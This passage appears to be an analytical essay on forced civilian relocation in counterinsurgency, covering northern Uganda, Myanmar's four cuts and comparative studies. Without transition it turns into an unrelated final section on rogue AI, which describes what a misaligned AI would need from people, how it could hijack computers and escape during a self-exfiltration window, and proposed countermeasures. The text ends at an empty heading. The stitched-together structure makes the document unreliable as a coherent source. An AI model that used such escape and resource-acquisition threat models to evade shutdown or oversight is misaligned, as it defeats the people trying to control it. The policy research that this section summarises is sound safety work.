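The health ministry had requested and approved the survey and helped carry it out. After the death toll became an election issue, the ministry withdrew its support, and in May 2006 the government rejected the findings. It also barred the researchers from submitting them to a journal. Checchi was defending his own work, but the outside evaluators he cites all judged the report valid, and an earlier survey had found an even higher death rate. MSF-Holland's *Internally Displaced Camps in Lira and Pader* (2004)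 reported 2.79 deaths per 10,000 people a day in a smaller group of camps in November 2004.

The order to move did not cause all the excess deaths. Some people would have died of AIDS at home, and the LRA would have killed others in their villages. But many deaths were avoidable even after people had moved. Surveys of the camps in Darfur, in western Sudan, mostly found death rates between 0.4 and 0.9, although Darfur was more dangerous and much harder to supply. In Acholi in 2005, more than 60 percent of clinical posts were vacant, and some camps relied on unskilled volunteers with failing malaria drugs.

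Food was the exception, as aid arrived steadily enough to keep malnutrition at moderate levels. People depended heavily on this aid. The 2006 United Nations appeal for northern Uganda came to $263 million, about $150 for each person it was meant to help. The Ugandan government could therefore keep a million farmers away from their fields for years without feeding them itself.

### How an order to move sorts people

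Lichtenheld, who did fieldwork in Uganda, argues that relocation appeals to armies partly because it gives them information, which Zhukov overlooks by treating relocation as brute force. A weak army cannot physically move everyone, so people have to decide whether to obey, and the army learns from what they decide.

Lichtenheld's argument starts from the difficulty of telling rebel supporters from loyal civilians. Some armies use ethnicity or past votes as a rough guide to loyalty, but these didn't help in Acholi, where the rebels and most of their victims belonged to the same group. The army used location instead. It announced where loyal people should be and treated those who stayed behind or went somewhere else as rebels, which Lichtenheld calls "guilt by location". Disobeying was dangerous and easy to see, so it looked like strong evidence of disloyalty. Obeying was weaker evidence of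 loyalty, since a rebel's helper could walk to a camp too, but inside the camp the government could more easily watch people and recruit them into militias.

One man said that many people in his area had ignored the first order to leave. The army then said it would treat anyone found in a village as a rebel collaborator and shoot them. A few days later it began bombing the villages, and the camps filled.

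Lichtenheld conducted 230 interviews in 2016 and 2017, many of them with officials, commanders and soldiers, and held 85 group discussions in the north and west of the country. He told people he was studying the war and usually let them bring up displacement themselves, which made a rehearsed defence less likely. He also checked their accounts against parliamentary minutes and local security reports. Still, officers were explaining decisions that had caused a disaster a decade or more earlier, and the need to identify rebels is easier to defend than most other reasons. He found his interviewees largely through referrals, so it is unclear how widely the army shared this reasoning at the time.

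Lichtenheld's other evidence comes from comparing the rebellions that Uganda faced between 1986 and 2006. Museveni's government relocated civilians while fighting some rebel groups but not others. Regime type cannot explain that difference, because the regime was the same throughout. If his theory is right, the army should have resorted to relocation where it lacked information and could not use ethnicity as a guide.

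This is a better design than comparing Uganda with a country such as Guatemala, but it rests on a handful of rebellions, and his dataset does not show the contrast. The dataset combines the LRA with rebels in the west and north-west in a single entry, coded as forced relocation, and codes the wars of 1990 to 1992 against three earlier northern and eastern groups the same way. The comparison therefore depends on the detailed local histories, which leave more room for judgement about what counts as an order to move.

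The wider data fit the idea that relocation appeals to overstretched governments. In Lichtenheld's statistical models, a government was much more likely to relocate civilians if it was also fighting another conflict. It was also more likely to do so if the rebels had foreign support. This second finding fits poorly with the idea that camps starve rebels, because a camp in Gulu does not cut off supplies from a base in Sudan.

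### What the sorting got wrong

Judging people's loyalty by their location only works if innocent people are able to stay where they are told to. In northern Uganda they often could not. The army treated being outside the camps as a sign of disloyalty, but some people presumably never heard the radio orders, and camp residents regularly had to go out to farm and collect firewood.

If even a small share of civilians enter forbidden areas, being found there is weak evidence that someone is a rebel. Suppose that on a given day one in a hundred of the 1.1 million displaced Acholi, or 11,000 people, was somewhere the army had forbidden. A southern Sudanese commander put the LRA at about 1,000 fighters in 2005, and the Ugandan government claimed there were only 400. If all 1,000 had been in Acholi, a soldier who treated everyone he found in a forbidden area as a rebel would have been right about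 8 percent of the time.

He would also have been wrong about many of the people he found with the LRA. UNICEF estimated that the group had abducted more than 20,000 children since 1986, so being with the rebels was poor evidence of supporting them. The threat to shoot could also keep fighters in the bush. A woman the LRA captured in May 2004 told Human Rights Watch that the forty fighters holding her wanted to surrender but were afraid the army would shoot them.

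The LRA also judged people's loyalty by where they lived. It regarded anyone living in a camp as a government supporter, and attacked the camps for that reason. A family that wanted no part in the war had nowhere safe to live, because each side treated people in the other's area as enemies.

### Why the LRA left Uganda

The camps had existed for six years by 2002, and the LRA was still fighting. While Sudan supplied the LRA, the group needed little from Acholi villages except recruits. It took recruits by force, and weakly guarded camps put thousands of potential abductees in one place.

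Sudan's support for the LRA weakened in stages. Sudan and Uganda agreed in 1999 to stop backing each other's rebels, and Sudanese aid reportedly declined after the United States listed the LRA as a terrorist organisation in 2001. In March 2002 Sudan let the Ugandan army attack LRA bases on its territory in Operation Iron Fist. The offensive at first made the war worse for northern Uganda, because the LRA fled back across the border, raided districts that had seen little fighting, and set off the wave of displacement that ended in the 48-hour order.

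The camps may have mattered more from then on, because the LRA needed food inside Uganda just as the army was emptying the countryside. The forty fighters who were afraid to surrender had gone three days without eating until they found a field of cabbages. But the LRA often attacked camps after aid agencies had handed out food, which suggests that its fighters had learned to steal relief supplies as a substitute for food from the countryside.

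In January 2005 Sudan made peace with its southern rebels, who had fought the LRA for years and now took over the government of the south. Their leader, John Garang, promised to expel the LRA from the south, but one of his commanders alleged that Sudanese officers in Juba were still supplying it in June. Later that year part of the LRA crossed into the Democratic Republic of Congo, and Kony followed in 2006. Peace talks that opened in July 2006 never produced a final agreement, but the LRA did not return to Uganda.

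The loss of Sudan's support fits this timing much better than the camps do. An amnesty passed in 2000 also drew away thousands of LRA fighters, and the army fought better in 2004 than it had before. The camps probably made life harder for an LRA already short of supplies, but there is little sign that they could have defeated it while Sudan was still helping. They did not win over the Acholi, who blamed the government for both the camps and its soldiers' abuses. Northerners voted against Museveni in 1996 and again in 2001.

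### Burma's four cuts

Burma, which its military rulers renamed Myanmar in 1989, has fought communist and ethnic insurgents for most of its history since independence in 1948. In the years after General Ne Win seized power in 1962, his army developed a doctrine called the four cuts, meant to deprive insurgents of food, funds, information and recruits. The army also burned houses to deprive them of shelter.

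The Burmese army classed areas as black if insurgents controlled them, brown if the two sides contested them, and white if it considered them safe. In a black or brown area, soldiers told villagers to move by a deadline to a site near a road or an army post. They then took or destroyed the food left behind and treated anyone who remained as an insurgent. Lichtenheld describes the same way of sorting civilians from insurgents in Uganda thirty years later. The British had used similar colours in Malaya, but they compensated the people they moved. Burmese villagers usually had to build their own huts at the new site, and often had to work for the army without pay.

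The doctrine's best-known success came in the Pegu Yoma, a range of forested hills north of Rangoon where the Communist Party of Burma had its headquarters. The army cleared the surrounding villages in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and in 1975 it killed the party's chairman and secretary there. Separation was easier in these hills because they had no foreign border and were surrounded by lowlands that the army could control. The communists had also weakened themselves by killing many of their own members in purges.

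The party survived the loss. Starting in 1968, it had built a second base in the north-east, along the border with China, which supplied it with weapons. The army could not starve it there. The base lasted until 1989, when the party's troops mutinied after China had reduced its aid.

The doctrine failed in Shan State, in eastern Myanmar. In 1996, the year that Uganda began filling its camps, Myanmar's army started clearing the centre of the state to isolate a Shan force led by Yawd Serk. The Shan Human Rights Foundation estimated that within two years the army had ordered more than 300,000 people to leave about 1,400 villages. Many crossed into Thailand instead of going to the relocation sites. With an open frontier behind it, Yawd Serk's force survived along the Thai border, and the government signed a ceasefire with it in 2011.

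### The four cuts since the 2021 coup

Myanmar's military overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021 and then shot protesters in the cities. Opponents of the coup formed hundreds of local militias, known as People's Defence Forces, and some of the older ethnic armies trained and armed them. For the first time in decades, the military faced a large revolt in the central plains of Sagaing and Magway, among the Burman majority from which it had drawn many of its soldiers.

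It responded there with the methods it had used in the hills. Columns of troops moved from village to village, burning houses and rice stores. Data for Myanmar, a group that tracks the burnings, had counted more than 100,000 destroyed houses by mid-2024, over half of them in Sagaing. The authorities also cut internet access across much of the region, which made it harder for villagers to warn one another about approaching troops.

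Since the coup the military has relied much more on aircraft, partly because its soldiers cannot safely reach many of the places it wants to hit. It kept bombing after the March 2025 earthquake, which killed thousands of people in central Myanmar. That May an air strike on a school in Sagaing killed more than 20 people, most of them pupils.

In the western state of Rakhine, the military used a blockade. After the Arakan Army, an ethnic Rakhine force, broke a ceasefire in November 2023, the military closed roads and waterways and restricted aid. In August 2025, the World Food Programme reported that 57 percent of families in central Rakhine could not meet their basic food needs, up from 33 percent in December 2024. The fighting and a shortage of aid funding also contributed to the hunger.

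The United Nations put the number of displaced people in Myanmar at more than 3.5 million in 2025, roughly ten times as many as before the coup. Some had fled fighting that was not aimed at moving them. But the army's actions in Sagaing are closer to depopulation than to the relocations of the 1960s, because it has seldom had anywhere secure to put people. Families hide in the forest, return to plant when the troops have left, or move to areas that the resistance controls. The army therefore cannot ration their food or recruit them, as it could in a guarded camp, and many end up living closer to the insurgents than before.

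### Has it weakened the resistance?

The resistance grew during the first four years, while the military was burning villages. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies began an offensive that took most of northern Shan State, and other groups joined elsewhere. The BBC World Service estimated in December 2024 that the military fully controlled 21 percent of the country, while ethnic armies and other resistance groups held 42 percent. By the end of that year the Arakan Army had captured 14 of Rakhine's 17 townships, despite the blockade.

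Militias were already forming in Sagaing in the spring of 2021, before the worst of the burning, which suggests that the burning did not create the insurgency. The coup and the shooting of protesters gave people reason enough to fight. The burning more likely kept the revolt going, since a young man who has lost his house and harvest has less to lose by joining a militia. Conscription, which the military began enforcing in 2024, pushed others to join. Nobody has separated these motives using data comparable to Zhukov's district records.

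The military recovered some ground in 2025. It regained Lashio, the largest town in northern Shan State, in April, and recaptured several towns on the road to China later in the year. When it held elections between December 2025 and January 2026, it did not attempt a vote in 65 of the country's 330 townships. It also left out many villages in the others, so the number of townships where it held a vote overstates how much of the country it controlled.

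China contributed more to this recovery than the four cuts did. It had closed border crossings and pressed the ethnic army holding Lashio to give the town back. In August 2025 the United Wa State Army, a force on the Chinese border that had been supplying weapons to other groups, said Chinese pressure had forced it to stop. By then the military also had tens of thousands of conscripts and more drones. The army still found the burned villages of Sagaing, where it had applied the doctrine most heavily, among the hardest places to govern.

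## How often separation works, and under what conditions

Relocation and food control helped some governments defeat insurgents and left others worse off. The table compares the campaigns from Cuba to Myanmar with three others in Greece, Mozambique and Rhodesia.

| Campaign | What the government tried to cut | Insurgents' external support | Government's resources | Military result | Political result | Civilian cost |
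|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1896–98 | Food, horses, recruits, movement | Smuggled arms, then American intervention | Large army, little money for relief | Insurgents weaker but undefeated | Spain lost the island | 150,000 to 500,000 deaths |
| South Africa, 1900–02 | Food, fodder, news, movement | Almost none | A rich empire's army | Commandos surrendered | Britain annexed both republics | At least 54,000 deaths in camps |
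| Western Ukraine, 1944–55 | Insurgents' families and helpers | Sporadic | A very large police state | Insurgents destroyed | Soviet rule until 1991, lasting hostility | About 195,000 to 266,000 deportees |
| Greece, 1946–49 | Food, recruits, shelter, information | Bases in three communist neighbours | Poor state, heavy American aid | Insurgents defeated | Government survived | About 700,000 displaced |
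| Malaya, 1950–60 | Food, money, recruits, information | None | High export revenue, capable officials | Insurgents defeated | Power passed to elected anti-communists | Over 500,000 resettled, over 30,000 deported |
| Kenya, 1952–56 | Food, money, recruits, ammunition | None | Colonial army, many local allies | Forest bands destroyed | Independence in 1963 under Kenyatta | About 50,000 excess deaths |
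| Algeria, 1954–62 | Food, shelter, recruits, imported arms | Bases in Tunisia and Morocco | Some 460,000 troops | Bands inside much weaker, army abroad intact | FLN won independence | Over 2 million in camps, perhaps 200,000 deaths |
| South Vietnam, 1962–63 | Food, recruits, information | Supplies and direction from North Vietnam | American aid, few trained officials | Hamlets collapsed | Generals overthrew Diem | Tens of thousands forced to move |
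| Mozambique, about 1967–74 | Food, recruits, information | Bases in Tanzania and Zambia | Poor colonial power fighting three wars | Insurgents advancing | Insurgents took power in 1975 | About a million relocated |
| Burma's Pegu Yoma, late 1960s to 1975 | Food, money, recruits, information | None that could reach the hills | Poor state, experienced army | Base destroyed | Party survived elsewhere until 1989 | No reliable count |
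| Rhodesia, about 1973–79 | Food, recruits, information | Bases in Mozambique and Zambia | Small white minority under sanctions | Insurgents growing | Insurgent leader won the 1980 election | Several hundred thousand relocated |
| Northern Uganda, 1996–2006 | Food, recruits, contact with villagers | Sudan, until it withdrew support | Poor state, aid agencies fed the camps | LRA left the country | Government survived, Acholi distrust | 19,000 to 30,000 excess deaths in half of 2005 alone |
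| Myanmar, since 2021 | Food, money, recruits, information | Some arms from groups on China's border | Aircraft and conscripts, too few troops to hold villages | Undecided | Undecided | Over 3.5 million displaced by 2025 |

### Greece, Mozambique and Rhodesia

Communist-led insurgents in Greece fought from the mountains with help from Yugoslavia, Albania and Bulgaria. The Greek army emptied villages near the insurgents' bases and moved the inhabitants to camps around the towns, and many other villagers fled there on their own. About a tenth of the population was displaced. The insurgents, who never had more than about 30,000 fighters, ran short of volunteers, so they conscripted villagers, including women.

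The Greek insurgents lost their last mountain bases in August 1949. By then the United States had been equipping the Greek army for two years, Yugoslavia had closed its border, and the insurgents had switched to holding fixed positions, where artillery and aircraft could reach them. Their shortage of recruits began well before the border closed, so emptying the villages probably contributed to their defeat, but nobody can say how much.

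Portugal moved about a million people in Mozambique into villages called *aldeamentos*. Small Wars Journal's *Necropolitics and Counterinsurgency* (2024) draws on a study by Jundanian from 1974, the year the war ended. Jundanian described the programme as rushed and badly funded. Many villages offered little beyond a basic water supply. Jundanian thought this produced a "boomerang effect", in which people who had lost their land turned to FRELIMO, the main insurgent movement.

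FRELIMO was gaining ground, but it also had secure bases in Tanzania and Zambia. The war in Mozambique ended after officers in Lisbon overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974. The same coup ended Portuguese rule in Angola, where resettlement had gone better in some districts. The political outcome is therefore weak evidence of how well the villages had worked.

Rhodesia's white-minority government built "protected villages" to separate Black farmers from two guerrilla armies. An article in Small Wars Journal finds that the villages had too few supplies and no effective self-defence, so insurgents could still get in, and that the villagers' loss of land and freedom increased support for the insurgents. The article relies on historians and on Weinrich's wartime research from 1977. The government was also fighting under international sanctions for a tiny part of the population, so better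 villages would probably not have saved it.

### What counts as success

Malaya is the usual example of success. A paper from the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) credits the New Villages with "severely hampering" the communists' local support, and Small Wars Journal calls Malaya "one of the few effective applications" of resettlement. Stubbs disputes even this case in *Debating the Malayan Emergency*.

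How many other campaigns count as successes depends on what the government had to achieve. Twelve of the campaigns in the first table have ended. Each row below adds a requirement to the ones in the rows above it.

| Requirement | Campaigns that qualify |
|---|---|
| Insurgent bands in the area mostly broke up or left | South Africa, western Ukraine, Greece, Malaya, Kenya, Algeria, Pegu Yoma, northern Uganda |
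| The government did not concede the insurgents' main aim within ten years | South Africa, western Ukraine, Greece, Malaya, Pegu Yoma, northern Uganda |
| Separation probably made a substantial difference | South Africa, western Ukraine, Greece, Malaya, Pegu Yoma |
| Relocated people stayed in their own region and few died as a result | Malaya, perhaps Greece and Pegu Yoma |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Malaya passes the second test because the communists wanted to rule the country, and independence gave power to their opponents. Kenya fails it because Mau Mau wanted an end to colonial rule and got it, although Britain left for other reasons too. On the last test, Economic History of Malaya's *The Emergency 1948–1960* counts just over 10,500 deaths from all causes in the conflict, 6,711 of them among insurgents and their supporters. The camps in South Africa killed at least five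 times as many people in two years.

The military historian Daniel Marston concludes that resettlement was part of only one successful modern campaign, Malaya. That is defensible only under the strictest definition of success. Greece is the clearest counterexample, since the government relocated people on a huge scale, won the war and stayed in power. Kenya was also a military success, though the campaign was terrible for the Kikuyu.

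India is another counterexample. From 1967 its army emptied 516 of the 764 villages in the Mizo hills, in the north-east, and grouped the inhabitants along roads. India kept the territory, and in 1986 the insurgents signed a peace agreement and joined the state's government. But the war lasted twenty years, so it is hard to credit relocation with much of the result. Marston's verdict is more useful as a warning that campaigns like Malaya's are rare than as a count of victories.

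The political scientist Anthony James Joes describes the opposite problem, in which a government fights well and still loses. In *Recapturing the Essentials of Counterinsurgency*, he points out that the guerrillas' military failure in Algeria and South Vietnam did not prevent the eventual political victory of "the guerrillas or their masters". In Algeria, the insurgents' political leaders were abroad, out of reach of the camps and the fence. In South Vietnam, the North Vietnamese army took Saigon in 1975, long after the strategic hamlets had gone.

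The definition of success also affects statistical results. *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000* (Zhukov 2007), a working draft, examines almost 200 insurgencies using two definitions. Under the lenient one, a government succeeds if it contains the insurgents' ability to keep fighting. Under the strict one, it must also control the disputed territory and make it secure. Democracies did best under the lenient definition, but wealth, military spending and other measures of state power predicted strict success far better than regime type did.

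Even with written definitions, classifying a war as a success or a failure takes judgement. Zhukov's draft lists Spain's war in Cuba from 1868 to 1878 among the failures, although Spain kept the island for another twenty years.

### Which wars to count

Historians have written most about programmes that were large, famous or disastrous, so the twelve finished campaigns are not a representative sample. Zhukov's list is broader, with 90 resettlement campaigns, but it includes 11 wars that ended with Native Americans on reservations. The United States won those wars, so including them raises the success rate, but a modern government can learn very little from them about whether to build guarded villages.

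Narrowing the dates a study covers can also change the answer. *Draining the Sea with Discretion* (Paik and Park, 2020) cites a survey by the political scientist Stephen Pampinella that found civilian displacement in 22 of 47 counterinsurgency operations between 1945 and 2000. A study that begins in the late 1970s would miss Malaya, Kenya, Algeria and the strategic hamlets.

### What the comparative studies found

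RAND's 2010 study, *Victory has a thousand fathers*, covered 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. The researchers recorded what each side did in every phase of each war, then compared wins with losses. They found that the government's ability to cut off the insurgents' tangible support, such as new personnel, equipment and money, was the "single best predictor" of its success.

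*Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012) tested 20 approaches to counterinsurgency on the same cases. The method records which conditions were present or absent in each war and looks for combinations that distinguish wins from losses. The number of good practices a government used, minus the number of bad ones, correctly distinguished wins from losses in all 30 wars. Repression often won a phase of a war but usually not the whole war, which matches what happened in Algeria.

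RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) added 41 insurgencies to an earlier 30, covering all 71 that had begun and ended since the Second World War. Every winning government had substantially reduced the insurgents' tangible support, shown commitment to winning, and adapted its methods. No losing government had done all three.

This is the best cross-national evidence that separation matters, but it is weaker than it sounds. The measures of reduced support include whether insurgents could replace their losses. Insurgents who cannot do so are already close to defeat, so the measure partly describes their defeat rather than explaining it. A perfect fit is also less convincing with only 30 wars and dozens of possible factors.

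RAND measured whether insurgents' support fell, and relocation is only one way to reduce it. France's border fence cut the flow of arms into Algeria, and diplomacy helped end Sudan's aid to the LRA. The finding supports cutting off insurgents' supplies, but it doesn't show that moving villagers is a good way to do it.

In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007), Downes generalizes from his explanation of the Boer defeat, arguing that indiscriminate violence can work when insurgents have few potential supporters and no outside help. A government can remove or guard everyone in a small population, so it no longer matters much whether its violence has made them angrier. The argument explains the Boer War well, but one favourable case cannot show how often these conditions are enough.

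Paik and Park ask why some displacement operations kill many more civilians than others. They compare three operations by South Korea's army between 1948 and 1953, two in the Chiri Mountain area and one on Jeju Island. They use government and guerrilla documents, oral histories and truth commission reports. They attribute the difference to "force integration", which depends on a stable chain of command, close supervision and the quality of the troops.

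According to one argument, better integration makes military success more likely, but civilian deaths are highest at intermediate levels of integration. Poorly controlled soldiers avoid the insurgents and rob civilians. Soldiers under moderate control know that commanders will check whether an area is empty but not how it was emptied. Killing the inhabitants may be quicker and safer for the soldiers than escorting them to a camp, and the unit can report the dead as insurgents. Commanders can prevent this only by closely supervising the operation itself.

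Comparing one army's operations over five years removes many differences between countries, but three operations is a very small sample, and anyone rating the army's control already knows how each operation ended. The argument still matters for judging military success, because a well-supervised army and a murderous one may both report that they have cleared the same area.

### Studies that explain the choice but not the result

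Other studies are often cited as evidence that "draining the sea" works, but they tested only when governments do it. In "Draining the Sea" (2004), the political scientists Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They found that mass killing, defined as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 civilians within five years, was much more likely in guerrilla wars, especially when the insurgents had strong civilian support or posed a serious military threat. This suggests that governments killed civilians as a military strategy, but it doesn't show that the strategy worked.

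Another analysis covers 135 counterinsurgency campaigns after 1945, of which 48 involved forced resettlement according to Zhukov's list. It estimates that the probability of resettlement rose from 23 to 61 percent when the government was a foreign occupier, and from 17 to 32 percent when the insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge across the border. The 90 percent interval for the second increase just includes zero.

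Resettlement was most common where insurgents had the most external support, but the rate did not rise steadily with support. Governments resettled people in 15 of the 47 campaigns where insurgents had no foreign support (32 percent), in 7 of the 39 where they had either aid or a refuge (18 percent), and in 26 of the 49 where they had both (53 percent). The statistical model assumes that each step up in support has a similar effect, so it does not capture the lower rate in the middle group. More than half of the campaigns with resettlement were ones where insurgents had both aid and a refuge.

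### The selection problem

Governments tend to relocate people in wars that are already going badly, so a low success rate may reflect the difficulty of those wars more than the effect of relocation.

Even if relocation helps governments win, those that use it can have a lower win rate than those that don't if they use it mostly in wars that are hard to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 wars are hard and 60 are easy. Without relocation, governments win 20 percent of the hard wars and 70 percent of the easy ones, and relocation raises both rates by 20 percentage points. If governments relocate people in 30 hard wars and 10 easy ones, they win 12 of the hard wars and 9 of the easy ones, or 53 percent overall. In the other 60 wars, they win 2 of the 10 hard ones and 35 of the 50 easy ones, or 62 percent overall.

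The bias can also make relocation look more effective than it is. A government needs troops and control of the roads before it can move people, so it may manage relocation only where it is already winning. Britain relocated most of Malaya's squatters after its troops had broken up the large insurgent units, and the largest Soviet deportation came after the Ukrainian insurgency had peaked. If relocation had no effect, but governments carried it out in 10 hard wars and 50 easy ones, they would win 37 of those 60 wars and 13 of the other 40. Relocation would then appear to almost double the chance of victory.

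Nobody knows which bias is larger across the full set of campaigns. Zhukov's matched comparison of Soviet operations in Ukraine reduces the problem, but it covers a single, unusually powerful police state.

Comparisons between wars cannot give a reliable success rate for relocation. They are more useful for finding the conditions that successful campaigns shared, especially when districts or periods within a single war can also be compared.

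### The conditions that recur

Of the conditions that favor success, a lack of external support has the strongest evidence. Insurgents had little or none in South Africa, western Ukraine, Malaya, Kenya and the Pegu Yoma, and lost militarily in all five. Where insurgents had foreign bases or suppliers, the government clearly won militarily only in Greece, where they lost their most important refuge just before the end. In a single war in Burma, the same army starved the communists out of isolated hills but could not do so on the Chinese border. Insurgents without foreign help are easier to defeat by any method, so some of this pattern would exist even if relocation achieved nothing.

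A small or distinct supporting population also helps, though the evidence is more mixed. It let Britain concentrate on the squatters in Malaya and the Kikuyu in Kenya, and it is central to Downes's account of the Boers. But the Acholi were also distinct, and confining almost all of them did not defeat the LRA while Sudan was supplying it. A smaller population costs less to guard and feed. When the population is distinct, it is easier for a government to decide whom to move, but also easier to punish a whole people for what a few have done.

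Money and administrators seem to affect how civilians are treated more than whether the campaign succeeds militarily. Komer puts the cost of Malaya's twelve-year campaign at under 800 million US dollars, most of it paid from the country's own tin and rubber revenue. The money paid for compensation, police and eventually clinics. Yet Burma's government cleared the Pegu Yoma with little money, while France spent far more in Algeria and lost. A rich government can also neglect the people it moves, as Britain did in South Africa.

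*Credible Commitments and Population Resettlement in Counterinsurgency Warfare* (Arsenault and Hochstein, 2022) argues that resettlement works better when people can believe the government's promises to improve their lives. The best support comes from Bender's 1972 research on Angola, as summarised in Small Wars Journal. In the north, where many people had already been displaced and could find work in the coffee industry, some adapted fairly well. In the east and south, Portugal uprooted people from their traditional lands and put many in poor, crowded villages, and more of them sided with the insurgents.

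Comparing districts within Angola is better than comparing Malaya with Vietnam, because the districts shared a government and an army. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of promises or services, because the northerners had jobs and had often left home before the programme began. Small Wars Journal overstates the case for kindness when it says that coercion was not a primary tool in Malaya, where carrying food to the insurgents was punishable by death.

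There is good evidence at the level of individual settlements that real protection matters. Insurgents overran poorly defended hamlets in South Vietnam, and the LRA killed and abducted people in Uganda's camps. Protection takes time, however, and resettlement in Malaya helped change the insurgents' plans before most of the settlements were secure. A weakly guarded settlement may therefore disrupt insurgents for some months, but it is unlikely to keep them out for years.

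Good intelligence probably matters too, but its separate effect is hard to measure. In Malaya and Kenya, controlling the villages helped the police get information, so intelligence was partly a result of separation. The Soviet police, by contrast, reduced attacks through deportation even in districts where they could not reliably tell insurgents from bystanders.

Governments often turn to relocation because they lack these advantages. Western forces in Afghanistan were foreigners with little local knowledge, and their opponents had a refuge across the border. Divergent Options' *An Assessment of Population Relocation in 21st Century Counterinsurgencies* concludes that relocation was not viable there, partly because it would have alienated the Afghans whose support those forces needed.

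## What a misaligned AI would need from people, and proposals to withhold it

A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that operates outside the control of its developer or any other authorised operator. Several papers published since mid-2025 propose ways to keep such a system from getting what it would need from people.

### What it would need, and who could refuse

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. The list omits money and human labour, but Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, cover both in an appendix on emergencies. The table combines the two approaches and adds the people who could refuse to provide these resources.

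| Need | Who supplies it | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud companies, AI developers, owners of private servers and home computers | The cloud company, or the owner of a hijacked machine who notices |
| Electricity | Power stations, grid operators, on-site generators | The grid operator, the data centre's owner, or a government with emergency powers |
| Network access | Internet providers, backbone and cable companies | For one site, its provider; for the whole internet, nobody acting alone |
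| Money | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges, paying customers | Banks and exchanges, and customers who know whom they are paying |
| Human labour | Technicians, freelancers, sympathisers, people it deceives | Each person it asks, and the platforms that offer the work |
| New chips and repairs | A few chip designers and factories, equipment makers, repair staff | Manufacturers, exporting governments, maintenance firms |

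A supplier can refuse a rogue AI only if it knows that it is supplying one. A cloud company can close a suspicious account, but an AI that hijacks a computer doesn't need the owner's permission. Theft is therefore an obvious substitute for willing suppliers of compute, and it would also reduce the AI's need for money.

Some shortages would take effect much sooner than others. A data centre that loses grid power can usually run on batteries and diesel for hours or a few days. Without a network connection, an AI could keep running on machines it already occupied but could not coordinate with copies elsewhere.

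A shortage of new chips would take years to matter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta training run on 16,384 AI chips that stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Chip faults caused about 59 percent of the stops. If each of those faults had destroyed one chip and none were replaced, the cluster would have lost about 10 percent of its chips in a year and half in six or seven years. Many faults clear after a restart, so the real losses were probably smaller. A cooling failure could stop the same cluster in an afternoon, so in the short run a misaligned AI would depend more on the people who maintain the building than on the factories that make the chips.

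### How long the dependence would last

An AI is self-sufficient if it could keep running, and replace its hardware and power supply, without human labour. Writers disagree widely about how soon this could happen.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is among the best-known accounts of AI depending on people only briefly. Its AI systems overtake the best human researchers during 2027. In one of the two endings, they then help governments build robot factories, and by 2030 they no longer need people. People cooperate throughout those three years, providing land, money and permission because they believe the systems are safe. A known rogue AI would have to build the same factories while suppliers refused to deal with it, and the scenario gives little idea of how long that would take.

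The difficulty of making chips is a strong reason to expect a misaligned AI to depend on people for longer. Barnett and colleagues point out that production is concentrated in dozens of large, expensive, fragile and highly advanced factories. They suggest that a worldwide halt to making AI chips could delay dangerous AI by decades. However, that estimate concerns systems nobody has built yet, and a rogue AI could run for years on existing chips.

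In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy because organisations adapt slowly and take particular care where mistakes are dangerous. Their argument is mostly about human organisations, and a rogue AI would not have to wait for their approval. But it would still need mines, chemical plants, power stations and chip factories that worked together, and robots able to repair all of them.

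Nobody has good evidence for how many years a misaligned AI would depend on people. The case for a long dependence is stronger if self-sufficiency means replacing advanced chips, which no country can make today without foreign suppliers.

Cutting the AI off might become impractical much earlier. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a capable AI has escaped when it still runs on identifiable machines and has no backup elsewhere. Once it had spread across large numbers of consumer devices, it would still depend on electricity that people generate, but power companies couldn't cut it off without also cutting off ordinary customers.

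An AI might also escape long before it could manage without people. The forum post *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* argues that a misaligned system of roughly human ability would face its own alignment problem, since it could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals. It might therefore flee instead of helping to build one. It would then lose people's willing support when it depended on them most.

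People could also become less willing to refuse an AI what it needs. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a loss of control that takes several years, as important industries come to rely on AI and workers lose the skills to do without it. A grid operator that needed AI to balance its supply could still switch off a data centre, but would have to accept blackouts.

### Identity checks and campaigns against cooperation

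"Know your customer" rules, which come from banking, require a bank to establish who a customer is before opening an account and then to watch for payments that do not fit what it knows about them. Barnett and colleagues suggest strong checks of this kind at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance platforms such as Upwork, to stop a rogue AI from spreading and accumulating resources. They also mention an alternative, proof of humanity, which establishes that a living person is behind an account but need not reveal the person's name.

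Proof of humanity could stop an AI from opening thousands of accounts that belong to no real person. It would do less against an AI with a human accomplice. A full identity check might not stop the accomplice either, but it would let investigators identify and question them.

Banks in most countries already check identities, while cloud companies have had looser rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models, but it had not adopted the rule by the time Barnett and colleagues wrote. Freelance platforms check identities mainly to prevent fraud, some more strictly than others. All of these businesses now have customers who use AI agents legitimately, so a check that excluded every non-human user would block a lot of ordinary commerce. It would also exclude people without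 identity papers.

To address human helpers, Barnett and colleagues also suggest a publicity campaign asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems. They mention it only briefly and do not rate how ready it is. A campaign needs no new technology, but people can act on it only if they recognise that a rogue AI is making the request. A freelancer who receives clear instructions and prompt payment has little reason to wonder who sent them. The campaign would probably work better on people who could see that the request itself was wrong, such as a technician asked to keep a server running after an order to shut it down. It would have the least effect on sympathisers and people who badly needed the money.

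Identity checks and refusals also don't protect computers that an AI can break into. Barnett and colleagues therefore propose a large effort to find weaknesses in computer systems before an emergency, so that an AI could take over fewer of them.

### Chip tracking

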